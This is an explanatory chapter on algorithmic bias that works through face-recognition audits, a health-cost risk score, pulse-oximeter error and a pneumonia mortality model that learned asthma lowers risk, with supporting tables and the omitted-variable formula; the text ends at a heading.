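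In April and May 2017 they tested software from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a service of the Chinese company Megvii. The table gives the percentage of each group that the software put in the wrong category.

| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |
| Darker women | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker men | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter women | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Lighter men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

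Darker-skinned women were about a fifth of the test set but accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors. Results by sex or skin type alone would have understated the error rate for this group. Face++ misclassified 21.3% of all women and 16.5% of all darker-skinned people, but 34.5% of darker-skinned women.

A shortage of dark faces does not easily explain the Face++ results, because the system was almost perfect on darker men. It had only two labels, so every woman it got wrong was labeled a man. Face++ seems to have favored the "male" label for dark-skinned faces, which raised its accuracy for men and lowered it for women. A different cutoff between the labels might have spread the errors more evenly, but the companies set the cutoffs and customers could not change them. IBM's system probably had a more basic problem with dark-skinned faces, since it also got 12% of darker men wrong.

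Older test sets would have hidden much of this. Darker women were 7.4% of the people in Adience, a 2014 benchmark for gender classification, and 4.4% of those in IJB-A, a 2015 benchmark that the US government had designed to be geographically diverse. Suppose the three systems had made the same errors on each group in a test with IJB-A's mix of people. Microsoft's overall error would have been 2.2% instead of 6.3%, Face++'s 3.3% instead of 10.0%, and IBM's 5.1% instead of 12.1%. (The real IJB-A pictures vary more in pose and lighting than official portraits do, so actual scores would differ.)

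Suresh and Guttag classify the unbalanced benchmarks as evaluation bias and think representation bias in the training data probably caused the errors. The first point is well supported, but the benchmarks can only partly explain why nobody noticed the errors, because the companies' documentation gave no benchmark results. The second point is an inference, because none of the companies disclosed its training data and the figures of 7.4% and 4.4% describe test sets.

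### Camera exposure as a rival explanation

Manufacturers often optimise default camera settings for lighter skin, so pictures of darker faces can lose detail. That would make the problem measurement bias, and the remedy would be better photography rather than more pictures.

The parliament portraits were open to this objection because those from Africa tended to have lower resolution and more varied poses than those from Europe. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on only the 437 South African portraits, which had consistent lighting and poses and included both lighter- and darker-skinned members. Microsoft's software misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and no one else. Face++ misclassified 36.0% of darker-skinned women and 0.5% of darker-skinned men, while IBM's software misclassified 33.1% of the women and 5.7% of the men in the same groups.

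This rules out differences between the countries' photographs as the main cause. It is weaker evidence against exposure, because one camera in one room can still record a dark face with less detail than a light one. The low error rates for darker men do not rule out exposure either, because a system that defaults to "male" when a picture lacks detail would classify those men correctly. The comparison also includes only about 27 lighter women.

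Buolamwini and Gebru also suggest that darker skin may go along with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data, and that these, rather than skin colour itself, may have caused the errors. That would still be representation bias, but adding darker faces without that variety might not fix it.

The follow-up, *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019), gives better evidence about exposure. It reported results on the same portraits as of August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Their error rates had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points for darker women and by 5.7 to 8.3 points overall. Only Face++ and IBM had started with error rates for darker women high enough to fall by 30.4 points, so at least one of them now misclassified only about 4% of these women.

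The portraits had not changed, so any detail the cameras had lost was still missing in 2018, when software classified nearly all of these women correctly. Lost detail is therefore a poor explanation for its failure on a third of them in 2017. However, the test set was available to download, so a company could have tuned its software to those particular faces.

The improvement shows that the gap was fixable. This is consistent with representation bias but does not prove it, because the companies may have added images of darker-skinned women to their training data, redesigned the model or moved the cutoff.

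Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had not named. Amazon's software misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%, although their overall error rates were only 8.7% and 6.6%. This suggests that public criticism pushed the three named companies to act, and that progress across the industry was not enough. The comparison would be stronger if someone had also tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, because they might have improved since then too.

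### Matching identities is a different task

Gender classification puts one face into a category. Identity matching compares two photographs, scores their similarity and counts them as a match if the score is above a threshold. The Gender Shades error rates therefore do not apply to the software that police use to look for suspects.

Identity matching can miss a match between two pictures of one person, which is a false negative, or match two different people, which is a false positive. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests algorithms from developers around the world, and its *FRTE Demographics* attributes these errors to different causes. False negatives depend strongly on image quality. They can result from too little light on dark skin, too much light on fair skin, or a camera at the wrong height for a very tall or short person. False positive rates differ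 between groups even in excellent pictures, which can happen when an algorithm is trained on too few images of a group. The algorithm may not learn the details that distinguish the group's members, so it gives different people from that group similarity scores that are too high.

This gives a rough way to tell the two explanations apart. Bad exposure should mainly cause missed matches, while too few training faces should mainly cause false ones. The division is not strict, since *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) shows that very low-resolution pictures can also produce false matches.

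Grother, of NIST, also presented results for one algorithm on men aged 20 to 35. At the same threshold, the algorithm wrongly matched about 1 in 24,000 pairs of men from Eastern Europe and 1 in 1,550 pairs from West Africa, a fifteenfold difference.

Some older research points more directly to training data. Buolamwini and Gebru cite a 2011 finding that algorithms from Western countries tended to do better on Western faces, and algorithms from Asian countries on Asian faces. Poor photographs could hardly explain a gap that reverses depending on where the algorithm was developed. Buolamwini and Gebru included Face++ to see whether gender classification followed the same pattern, but their test set had no Asian parliaments, so it could not show whether Face++ had an advantage on Asian faces.

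### British police software, 2025 and 2026

Britain's National Physical Laboratory has tested several police systems on images of 401 volunteers, who agreed to this use and stated their own ethnicity. Gender Shades used public portraits labelled by people other than the subjects. Relying on consent made the British set smaller, with 60 Black women compared with about 270 darker-skinned women in Gender Shades. The British volunteers came from acting agencies and the police cadets, so they may not be typical of their groups.

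The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) examined version 5.5 of a Cognitec algorithm that police use to search the Police National Database. The testers searched for the volunteers among about 180,000 custody photographs, roughly 30,000 for each sex in each of three ethnic groups. When a volunteer's picture was in the database, the algorithm ranked it first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The differences between groups appeared when the testers applied a threshold.

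| | False match when the person is not in the database, threshold 0.8 | Correct match when the person is in the database, threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | 9.9% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 83.0% |
| Asian women | 3.0% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 99.0% |
| White women | 0.1% | 92.1% |
| White men | 0.0% | 90.5% |

The overall rate of false matches was 2.7%, but the rate for Black women was again much higher. The exact figure for Black women is uncertain because there were only 60 of them, but its standard error of 2.6 points is far too small to explain the gap. The database was balanced, so the gap can't be due to Black women having more people of their own group to be confused with.

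At a threshold of 0.9, the algorithm made no false matches for anyone, but the share of people it correctly found fell from 99.0% to 91.9%. Police therefore have a reason to prefer a lower threshold. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that forces successfully opposed a measure against the bias after complaining that it gave them fewer potential suspects. False matches can lead to wrongful arrests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests linked to face recognition in the United States by March 2026.

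Who is falsely matched also depends on whom police search for, because most false matches come from the same group as the person in the picture. When searches were spread evenly across the groups, Black women made up 37% of the top false matches at a threshold of 0.7. When the testers reweighted the searches to match British arrest numbers, that share fell to 9%.

The laboratory did not investigate why the Cognitec algorithm performed unequally, but it tested a replacement on the same photographs. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that, across a range of thresholds, Idemia's algorithm found every volunteer who was in the database and produced no false matches. When the testers loosened the threshold until 5% of searches gave a false match, they found significant differences by age but not by sex or ethnicity. Photo quality alone therefore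 cannot explain Cognitec's false matches.

Idemia's results may be due to better training data or a better algorithm. The police were using an old version of Cognitec's software, and the company told Biometric Update that later upgrades had greatly reduced bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). General improvements can shrink gaps in error rates between groups even when no one is trying to shrink them, since a system that makes no mistakes has no gaps. NIST found in 2019 that the most equitable algorithms for searching a database were also among the most accurate.

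Missed matches followed a different pattern, with both algorithms at strict thresholds finding Asian volunteers most often (97.9% for Cognitec and 97.4% for Idemia), then white volunteers (91.3% and 95.2%), then Black volunteers (86.9% and 92.5%). Because both companies' algorithms ranked the groups in the same order on the same pictures, the pictures may be partly responsible, as one would expect from NIST's account. They can't be the whole explanation if the results by sex are right, because Cognitec missed Black men more often than Black women and Idemia did the reverse. But Cognitec's difference between the sexes fell just short of statistical significance, so it may be due to chance.

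The laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested software that compares passers-by with a watchlist, using video of the volunteers walking past police cameras in London. At a threshold that some forces have used, recognition rates ranged from 86% for white men to 94% for Black men, a difference that was not statistically significant. Rates varied slightly more by location and date, from 84% to 93%. Even with a watchlist of 180,000 pictures, only three volunteers triggered a false alert at that threshold, too few to compare groups. At a looser threshold, the differences in false alerts became statistically significant, and with a watchlist of 18,000 pictures the laboratory judged the software not equitable.

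All the filming took place on sunny days, so the test provides little evidence about recognition in poor light, where underexposure of dark skin would be most likely to cause missed matches.

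## Medical risk scores built on spending and on misread oxygen levels

A hospital looking for the patients who most need extra care has no record of how much care each person needs. It therefore can't count an algorithm's mistakes the way testers of face-analysis software did, since they knew who was in each picture. The manufacturer of a widely used American algorithm trained it to predict what each patient costs, which every insurer records. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) showed that this label led the algorithm to pass over Black patients who were sicker than the White patients it selected.

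### How the algorithm chose patients

American health systems run care management programmes that give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. These programmes are expensive, so hospitals use risk scores to decide whom to enrol. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million Americans a year.

The algorithm takes a year of a patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs. From these it predicts the patient's total medical costs in the following year. It does not use race. The hospital in the study automatically marked patients for enrolment if they scored above the 97th percentile. It referred other patients above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether the programme would help.

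Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients, all of them insured, from 2013 to 2015. They also had the algorithm's inputs, its label and the patients' later health records. This let them trace the bias to its source, whereas Buolamwini and Gebru could only infer why commercial face software failed.

Cost was a defensible label because sick people usually cost more to treat and the programmes exist partly to save money. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, it judged them by how well they predicted cost. But the programmes do not reduce spending overall. They mainly prevent the sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home.

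### Sicker at the same score

If the score measured need, Black and White patients with the same score would be equally ill. But at the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8.

Laboratory results and vital signs showed the same pattern. At equal scores, Black patients had worse diabetes, kidney function and anaemia, and higher cholesterol, than white patients. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 points higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was 0.6 points higher. Based on clinical trials and long-term studies, Obermeyer and colleagues associate a blood pressure difference of that size with 7.6% higher mortality and an HbA1c difference of that size with 30% higher mortality.

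A made-up example shows how predicting cost produces this gap. Suppose each chronic condition costs $2,000 a year to treat fully, and one group of patients receives only four fifths of the treatment it needs. Treating a patient in that group who has five conditions costs 5 × $2,000 × 0.8 = $8,000. Treating a patient in the other group who has four conditions, all fully treated, also costs $8,000. An algorithm that predicts cost perfectly would give both patients the same score, although the first is sicker.

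Average spending on Black patients was $1,801 a year lower than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 lower than on White patients with the same specific conditions. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

Poorer patients with insurance may still live far from a clinic, lack transport, or be unable to leave a job or a child to see a doctor. Race can also affect care directly. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor. Other research found that Black patients trust the health system less, and that some doctors misjudge their tolerance of pain. Obermeyer and colleagues do not measure how much each cause contributes.

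The researchers estimated how many Black patients the algorithm passed over by simulating a programme without the gap. They replaced White patients just above the enrolment threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the Black and White patients near the threshold were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

### What the usual checks would have shown

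An auditor who ran the usual tests for racial bias on this algorithm would probably have approved it. The selection rates below are calculated from the study's figures, and the other numbers come directly from the study.

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average score (percentile) | 52 | 50 |
| Selection rate at the 97th percentile | about 4.5% | about 2.8% |
| Actual cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
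| Actual cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The algorithm selected Black patients too rarely for how ill they were, although its selection rate seems to favour them, at about 1.6 times that of White patients. Black patients were much sicker on average, with 1.90 active conditions to White patients' 1.20, so they cost more overall despite the spending gap.

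Checking calibration would not have revealed the fault either. Patients with the same score went on to cost roughly the same regardless of race, so the algorithm was right about what it was built to predict. Only the last row of the table shows the problem, because it compares the score with an outcome other than the label.

More data or a better learning method would have made the cost predictions more accurate but not fairer. Adding race as an input would hardly have helped, because patients of different races with the same score already had nearly the same average costs. Withholding race did not help because unequal access to care also affects the other inputs. A patient who saw few specialists last year has lower past costs and perhaps fewer recorded diagnoses. In simulations by Baumann and colleagues, withholding group membership corrected for a biased label only when the features contained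 no information about the group.

Doctors could in principle have corrected the scores of the patients referred to them. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked patients at random within each score band, keeping each band's actual enrollment rate, 18.3% would have been Black. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but their test gives a P value of 0.83, so the difference may be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health in each band would have raised the share to 26.9%.

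### Training the same model on another label

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on two thirds of the hospital's data and tested them on the rest. They used the same method each time, left out race and changed only the label. The first model predicted total cost. The second predicted avoidable cost, meaning the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays. The third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year.

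For each model, the table shows the share of total costs, avoidable costs and chronic illness found among the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

| Label used in training | Share of total cost | Share of avoidable cost | Share of active conditions | Black share of those selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
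| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of selected patients. The new model was worse at finding patients with high total costs but almost as good at finding those with high avoidable costs, which the programme can reduce. A hospital that wants to save money through the programme would therefore lose little by choosing the fairer label. Avoidable cost is an attractive compromise, since the model trained on it found the most avoidable spending and still selected about 50% more Black patients than the model trained on total cost.

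The 26.7% from the relabelling experiment is a better guide to what a hospital could achieve than the 46.5% from the earlier simulation, because the simulation compared patients by the conditions they turned out to have, which no model can know in advance. The two also had different starting points. The patients selected by the manufacturer's algorithm, which the simulation used, were 17.7% Black, while those selected by the retrained cost model were 14.1% Black.

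The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a new label that combined health with cost, leaving the rest of the system unchanged. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

That figure makes the new label look slightly better than it is, because the label includes health and the test counts chronic conditions. It also comes from a trial. When the study appeared, the researchers and the manufacturer were still working on a version for a future release. Even so, the replication shows that the manufacturer already had the data to find the fault but had been comparing its predictions with the wrong outcome.

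### Later work on choosing a label

The relabelling experiment required thousands of linked health records and three trained models. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, published in 2025, describes a less demanding method called AEquity, which compares how readily a model can learn each group's data under different labels. On the health-cost problem, it needed 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available records, to identify the least biased of the same three labels. A hospital could use such a method before building a risk score, but only to choose among outcomes it already records.

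Another approach is to test whether a finished model predicts the wrong thing. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, proposes naming a forbidden quantity that the model should not be predicting, and one or more acceptable outcomes. After adjusting the scores to each outcome in turn, the tester measures the average prediction error, or loss. The model passes only if its loss on the forbidden quantity is larger than its loss on every acceptable outcome:

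E[loss on forbidden quantity] > E[loss on acceptable outcome j], for every j

The result depends heavily on which quantity the tester forbids. The health algorithm gave Black and White patients almost the same average score, so it predicted race poorly and would probably pass if race were the forbidden quantity. A more revealing test would forbid high spending and accept a high number of chronic conditions, but a tester would think of that only after suspecting that cost was the problem. Coston also notes that a failed test is inconclusive, because a valid model can also fail.

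Coston argues that developers who fail to establish validity should reconsider the choice of label, the data and even whether to build a predictive model at all. This advice fits the cost case well. Developers who find unequal error rates often keep the label and add a fairness penalty to the training instead.

Some teams have no better label to switch to. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) says that methods that adjust training to correct for a biased label rely on strong assumptions about how the bias arose. It also cites a finding by Zanger-Tishler and co-authors that removing selected features can improve predictions of the true outcome when the label is biased. For example, if patients who live far from a hospital get less care, a model that uses distance can predict cost more accurately by giving those patients lower scores. Without distance, the model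 would predict cost less accurately but may rank patients better by illness.

### Oxygen readings that are too high

The error in the cost case was in the label, whereas pulse oximeters introduce error into a feature that hospitals record constantly. The device usually clips onto a finger, shines light through the skin and estimates how much of the blood's oxygen-carrying capacity is in use. Skin pigment also absorbs light, and the original developers worked on the device with populations that were not racially diverse. A laboratory can measure the same quantity directly in blood from an artery.

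The most dangerous error is a reassuring reading in a patient who is short of oxygen. In occult hypoxemia, or hidden low oxygen, the oximeter shows 92% to 96% but a blood sample shows less than 88%. The main hospital evidence comes from patients who had both measurements within ten minutes of each other. They included patients receiving extra oxygen at the University of Michigan Hospital between January and July 2020, and intensive care patients at 178 hospitals in 2014 and 2015.

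| Hidden low oxygen among readings of 92% to 96% | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 88 of 749 (11.7%) | 99 of 2,778 (3.6%) |
| 178 hospitals | 160 of 939 (17.0%) | 546 of 8,795 (6.2%) |

The rate for Black patients was about three times as high in both groups. Poor circulation can also distort readings, so the researchers adjusted the Michigan figures for age, sex and a cardiovascular health score. The rates barely changed, at 11.4% and 3.6%.

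Larger studies have found a smaller gap. In 2023, *Clinical Outcomes Associated With Overestimation of Oxygen Saturation by Pulse Oximetry* reported on 24,504 Covid-19 patients with paired measurements. Hidden low oxygen occurred at least once in 18.3% of Black patients and 13.0% of White patients. These percentages count patients rather than readings, so they can't be compared directly with the Michigan figures. The rate was highest among Hispanic patients, at 20.9%, which suggests that skin colour is not the only cause.

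*Performance of pulse oximeters as a function of race* (2024) casts more doubt on the role of skin colour in oximeter errors. It compared 4,030 pairs of readings from 579 patients whose skin pigmentation researchers had graded. The average error was only 0.23 percentage points, and it found no clinically significant link between error and pigmentation grade. Skin colour also varied widely within each racial category.

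Small average errors do not rule out a serious problem, however, because the occasional large errors are the dangerous ones. In that study, individual errors had a standard deviation of 2.6 points, and average errors differed by up to 0.9 points between racial groups. If errors follow a bell curve with that standard deviation, a device that is right on average will read at least 4 points too high about 6% of the time, and one that reads 1 point too high on average will do so about 12% of the time.

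How much harm results is less certain. A 2024 review, *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, concluded that hidden low oxygen is probably more common in Black patients than in White patients, and that patients with it have worse outcomes. It found too little evidence to draw firm conclusions about racial differences in that harm.

### What the error does to a risk model

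Suppose a model estimates the risk of hidden low oxygen using only an oximeter reading of 92% to 96%. In the Michigan data, 187 of 3,527 such readings from Black and White patients hid low oxygen, so the model would estimate a risk of 5.3% for every patient. That is somewhat too high for White patients, whose actual rate was 3.6%, and less than half the actual rate of 11.7% for Black patients. A model that also used race could learn the two rates separately. Blinding the model to race therefore does harm here, as it did when Baumann and colleagues mismeasured a feature in their simulation.

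Race is a crude basis for a correction, though. If pigment causes the misreadings, the adjustment would be too large for a Black patient with light skin and too small for a dark-skinned patient from another group. Measured skin tone would be a better feature, but hospitals do not routinely record it.

A model may be able to infer race even when race is left out of its inputs. *Bias in vital signs* (2025) tested how well models could work out a patient's ethnicity from heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen level. It scored them by AUC, the chance that a model correctly orders two patients from different groups, where 0.5 is guesswork. The AUC was 0.60 with oxygen levels from an arterial line and 0.72 with oximeter readings, so the device's error seems to add information about ethnicity that the blood itself does not contain. A model could use that information to correct the readings, or to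 reproduce some other racial difference in its label.

Other vital signs can partly correct these errors. A 2025 study, *Development and validation of a bedside-available machine learning model to predict discrepancies*, used 19,804 data points from intensive care to predict when an oximeter was reading too high. Low body temperature, low blood pressure and fast breathing were warning signs. The model reached an AUC of 0.70 in an exploratory test over time. It might help a doctor decide which patients should have a blood test, but it is too inaccurate to replace the test.

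### Fixing the device

A better oximeter would correct the reading for doctors and for every model that uses it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first warned about the accuracy of oximeters in 2021. In January 2025 it issued a draft of new testing standards, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025).

The draft recommends that manufacturers test each new device on at least 150 healthy adults while lowering their oxygen levels in a laboratory. Testers would divide the participants into three skin-tone groups, each with at least a quarter of the participants, and collect at least 3,000 pairs of oximeter and blood measurements. The average error should differ between groups by less than 1.5 percentage points when blood oxygen is above 85%, and by less than 3.5 points when it is between 70% and 85%. Testers would measure skin colour with an instrument where the sensor sits, instead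 of relying on race.

The 1.5-point limit may be too generous. In the bell-curve calculation above, a device that reads 1.5 points too high on average would be at least 4 points too high about 17% of the time, nearly three times the rate of an unbiased device. A manufacturer would have to show with statistical confidence that the difference is below the limit, so most devices that pass should do better than this. But the tests use healthy volunteers, who do not have the poor circulation that makes readings less reliable in intensive care.

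The recommendations would not be binding even in final form. Healthcare Dive reported that the FDA also wants manufacturers of existing oximeters to test them for unequal performance and submit the results, and that it plans to publish a list of devices that perform equally well. The guidance was still a draft as of October 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalising it is a second-tier priority for fiscal year 2027, to be done if resources permit.

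### Checking a feature and checking a label

A blood sample can show the error in a patient's oximeter reading. Researchers can also directly measure how this error affects a model by training the same model once on oximeter readings and once on blood values, as Martins, Matos and colleagues (2024) did in *Evaluating the Impact of Pulse Oximetry Bias in Machine Learning*. The cost algorithm cannot be tested this way because no laboratory test measures how much care a person needs, so Obermeyer and colleagues had to compare one imperfect proxy with several others.

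A calibration check by race would expose the oxygen error, because the model estimated a 5.3% risk for everybody, while blood samples show that 11.7% of the Black patients' readings hid low oxygen. The faulty readings affect the prediction but not the blood samples used to check it. The same kind of check would miss the cost error because the outcome used for checking is itself faulty, so the prediction and the outcome are wrong in the same direction and appear to agree.

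This advantage disappears if the faulty feature influences the label. Doctors use oximeter readings to decide who needs oxygen or a ventilator, and *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care* (2025) tries to isolate how racial differences in the readings affect the decision to ventilate. Suppose a hospital trains a model to predict which patients will go on a ventilator. If a falsely high reading led a doctor to withhold ventilation from a Black patient who needed it, that patient's record looks like the record of someone who did not need it. The oximeter's error then affects both the feature and the label, and a calibration check could miss it as completely as it missed the cost problem.

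Doctors draw arterial blood mainly from patients they are worried about, and a falsely high oxygen reading makes them less worried. The hospital studies can therefore count hidden low oxygen only among patients who had a blood test.

### Unequal access as historical bias

The spending figures in the cost case were accurate, since insurers did spend less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. In *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) attribute the difference to systemic racism that has impeded access to treatment. If they are right, the spending gap is historical bias. It becomes measurement bias when a hospital uses spending to measure need.

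Measurement bias and historical bias are both correct descriptions, but they suggest different remedies. Changing the label lets a manufacturer select patients more fairly within months, but leaves access to care unequal for everybody outside the programme. Equal access would narrow the spending gap itself, making cost a better proxy for need without any change to the algorithm. A manufacturer can change the label but not access to care, so measurement bias is the more useful diagnosis for it, while the historical diagnosis matters more for a health system or a government.

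Black patients in the study had 58% more active conditions than White patients, although they were almost three years younger on average. Part of that difference may also be unjust, but a model that predicts illness should not remove it. A care programme gives its places to the sickest patients, so recording their worse health accurately directs more help to them. In lending, by contrast, a historical disadvantage lowers a person's chance of getting a loan.

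The replacement label also has a weakness, because a condition enters the records only after a doctor has diagnosed it. Black patients in the study were sicker than White patients but made fewer outpatient visits, 4.31 a year against 4.94. Some of their illnesses may therefore be missing from the count of chronic conditions, in which case the true gap in health at equal scores was larger than the recorded 4.8 conditions to 3.8. Kusner and Loftus advise modellers who cannot observe access to care to state how they assume it affects the recorded quantities and to test how much the results depend on that assumption. A hospital could also examine a random sample of patients who rarely see a doctor, to find out how much illness is missing from its records.

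## A pneumonia model that learned asthma lowers the risk of death

The health-cost algorithm and the oximeter both relied on a recorded quantity that was a poor proxy for another. A model can also go wrong when every recorded value is accurate but an important quantity is missing. In the mid-1990s, American researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One model produced a rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die than others. The project's doctors considered asthma a serious danger for pneumonia patients. They thought the patients with asthma had survived because they received faster and more intensive treatment, which was not among the model's features.

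### The data and the plan

The researchers wanted to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients they could safely treat at home. Pneumonia was the sixth leading cause of death in the United States and led to more than 900,000 hospital admissions in 1987. Treating patients at home was far cheaper, and people with mild cases were usually more comfortable there.

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 adults from 78 hospitals. The 46 features included age, asthma, breathing rate, blood tests and chest X-ray findings, and the label was whether the patient died in hospital, as about 11% did. The models performed well. Of the 30% of test patients each model rated most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5% died.

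Every patient in these records was in hospital, and no feature described their treatment. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) pointed out in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* that a model trained on this database had learned the risk of death for inpatients. To use such a model to decide whom to admit, Cooper and colleagues had to assume that a patient with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home. They could not ethically test this by randomly assigning patients to home or hospital, because some severely ill people would have ended up at home.

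### How the researchers noticed the rule

Neither of these papers mentions the asthma rule. The story comes from Rich Caruana, a member of the project, who told it with co-authors in 2015 and on his own in 2017.

Ambrosino's program produced rules that anyone could read, such as one that predicted low risk for patients under 23 whose blood oxygen was above a certain level. A neural network was more accurate, but nobody could see what it had learned. Caruana (2017) reports in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the rule-learning program learned a rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. The researchers asked the doctors about it at the next project meeting.

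The doctors thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals probably admitted most pneumonia patients with asthma immediately, perhaps straight to intensive care. People with asthma also pay attention to their breathing, so they may seek help sooner.

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues state the intensive-care explanation as fact, while Caruana's later account includes the doctors' qualifier, "probably". Neither account compares the treatment of patients with and without asthma, so the explanation rests on clinical judgement. The evidence for the pattern itself is stronger, because Caruana and colleagues found it again when they applied a newer method to the same 14,199 records.

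Another possible explanation is that hospitals admitted asthma patients more readily. Suppose doctors admitted almost everyone who had both asthma and pneumonia, but admitted other pneumonia patients only if they looked very ill. The asthma patients in a hospital database would then include more mild cases, and fewer of them would die even if everyone received the same treatment. Blood tests and vital signs would show some of this difference in severity, but probably not all of it. If this explanation is right, sending the mildest asthma patients home would be less dangerous than the usual account implies. Treatment records would help to decide between the two explanations.

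### Why the researchers gave up the neural network

The researchers chose logistic regression for the planned clinical trial, even though the neural network had a higher AUC on one of the project's two datasets (0.86 against 0.77). Logistic regression is a standard method that gives each feature a weight and adds up the results.

Logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the researchers could correct this by changing one weight. They knew ways to fix the neural network's handling of asthma too, but they worried that it might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed. Caruana and colleagues give the example of pregnant women, who might also receive aggressive treatment and therefore look safe to send home.

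The 2015 analysis supports this concern. It used a generalised additive model, which learns a separate curve for each feature and adds the curves together:

risk score = baseline + f1(age) + f2(asthma) + f3(breathing rate) + …

The version they used also had terms for some pairs of features. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression on these records, with an AUC of 0.858 against 0.843, and doctors could inspect every curve. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death, and Caruana says heart disease did too. The rule-learning program had not found the patterns for chest pain or heart disease. Caruana believes the 1990s neural network had learned them, but nobody could look inside it to check.

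Other curves also seem to reflect what doctors did. Patients without a recorded blood urea nitrogen test had a lower predicted risk, probably because doctors did not order the test for people who looked well. Risk rose suddenly at age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement or a change of insurance could explain the first jump. They also suggest that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, although the second jump could be an artefact of the model. In a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) warned that jumps at round numbers almost always come from human behaviour or policy. An unexpected jump can therefore be a clue that a variable is missing.

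### The omitted-variable formula

A standard formula shows how far a missing quantity distorts the weight on a feature that remains. Suppose an outcome Y depends on two quantities, X1 and X2:

Y = α + β1·X1 + β2·X2 + ε

Here α is a constant, and ε is random variation that averages zero whatever the values of X1 and X2. The number β1 is the change in Y when X1 rises by one unit and X2 stays the same.

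An analyst who has no data on X2 can only fit a line that predicts Y from X1. The slope of the best-fitting line is Cov(X1, Y) / Var(X1), where the covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together and the variance measures how much one quantity varies. Replacing Y with the right-hand side of the equation gives:

Cov(X1, Y) = β1·Var(X1) + β2·Cov(X1, X2)

The constant α drops out because it never varies, and ε drops out because it is unrelated to X1. Dividing by Var(X1) gives the slope:

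**slope on X1 = β1 + β2 · Cov(X1, X2) / Var(X1)**

The last fraction is the average change in X2 that goes with a one-unit rise in X1. If X1 is a yes-or-no feature such as asthma, the fraction is the difference in average X2 between people with and without asthma.

Omitting X2 distorts the slope on X1 only if X2 affects the outcome (β2 is not zero) and is correlated with X1 (the covariance is not zero). If X2 affects the outcome but is uncorrelated with X1, omitting it makes predictions less precise but leaves the slope correct. That is why dropping salary from the simulated loan data had little effect on the gap between men and women until historical bias linked salary to sex.

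The direction of the error depends on the signs of β2 and the covariance.

| | X2 tends to be higher when X1 is higher | X2 tends to be lower when X1 is higher |
|---|---|---|
| X2 raises the outcome | Slope too high | Slope too low |
| X2 lowers the outcome | Slope too low | Slope too high |

Intensive care lowers the risk of death, and asthma patients get more of it, so the estimated slope on asthma is too low. If the bias is larger than β1, the slope changes sign and asthma appears to protect patients. When a model has many features, the bias depends on the part of the association between X1 and X2 that the other features do not explain.

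### Asthma in numbers

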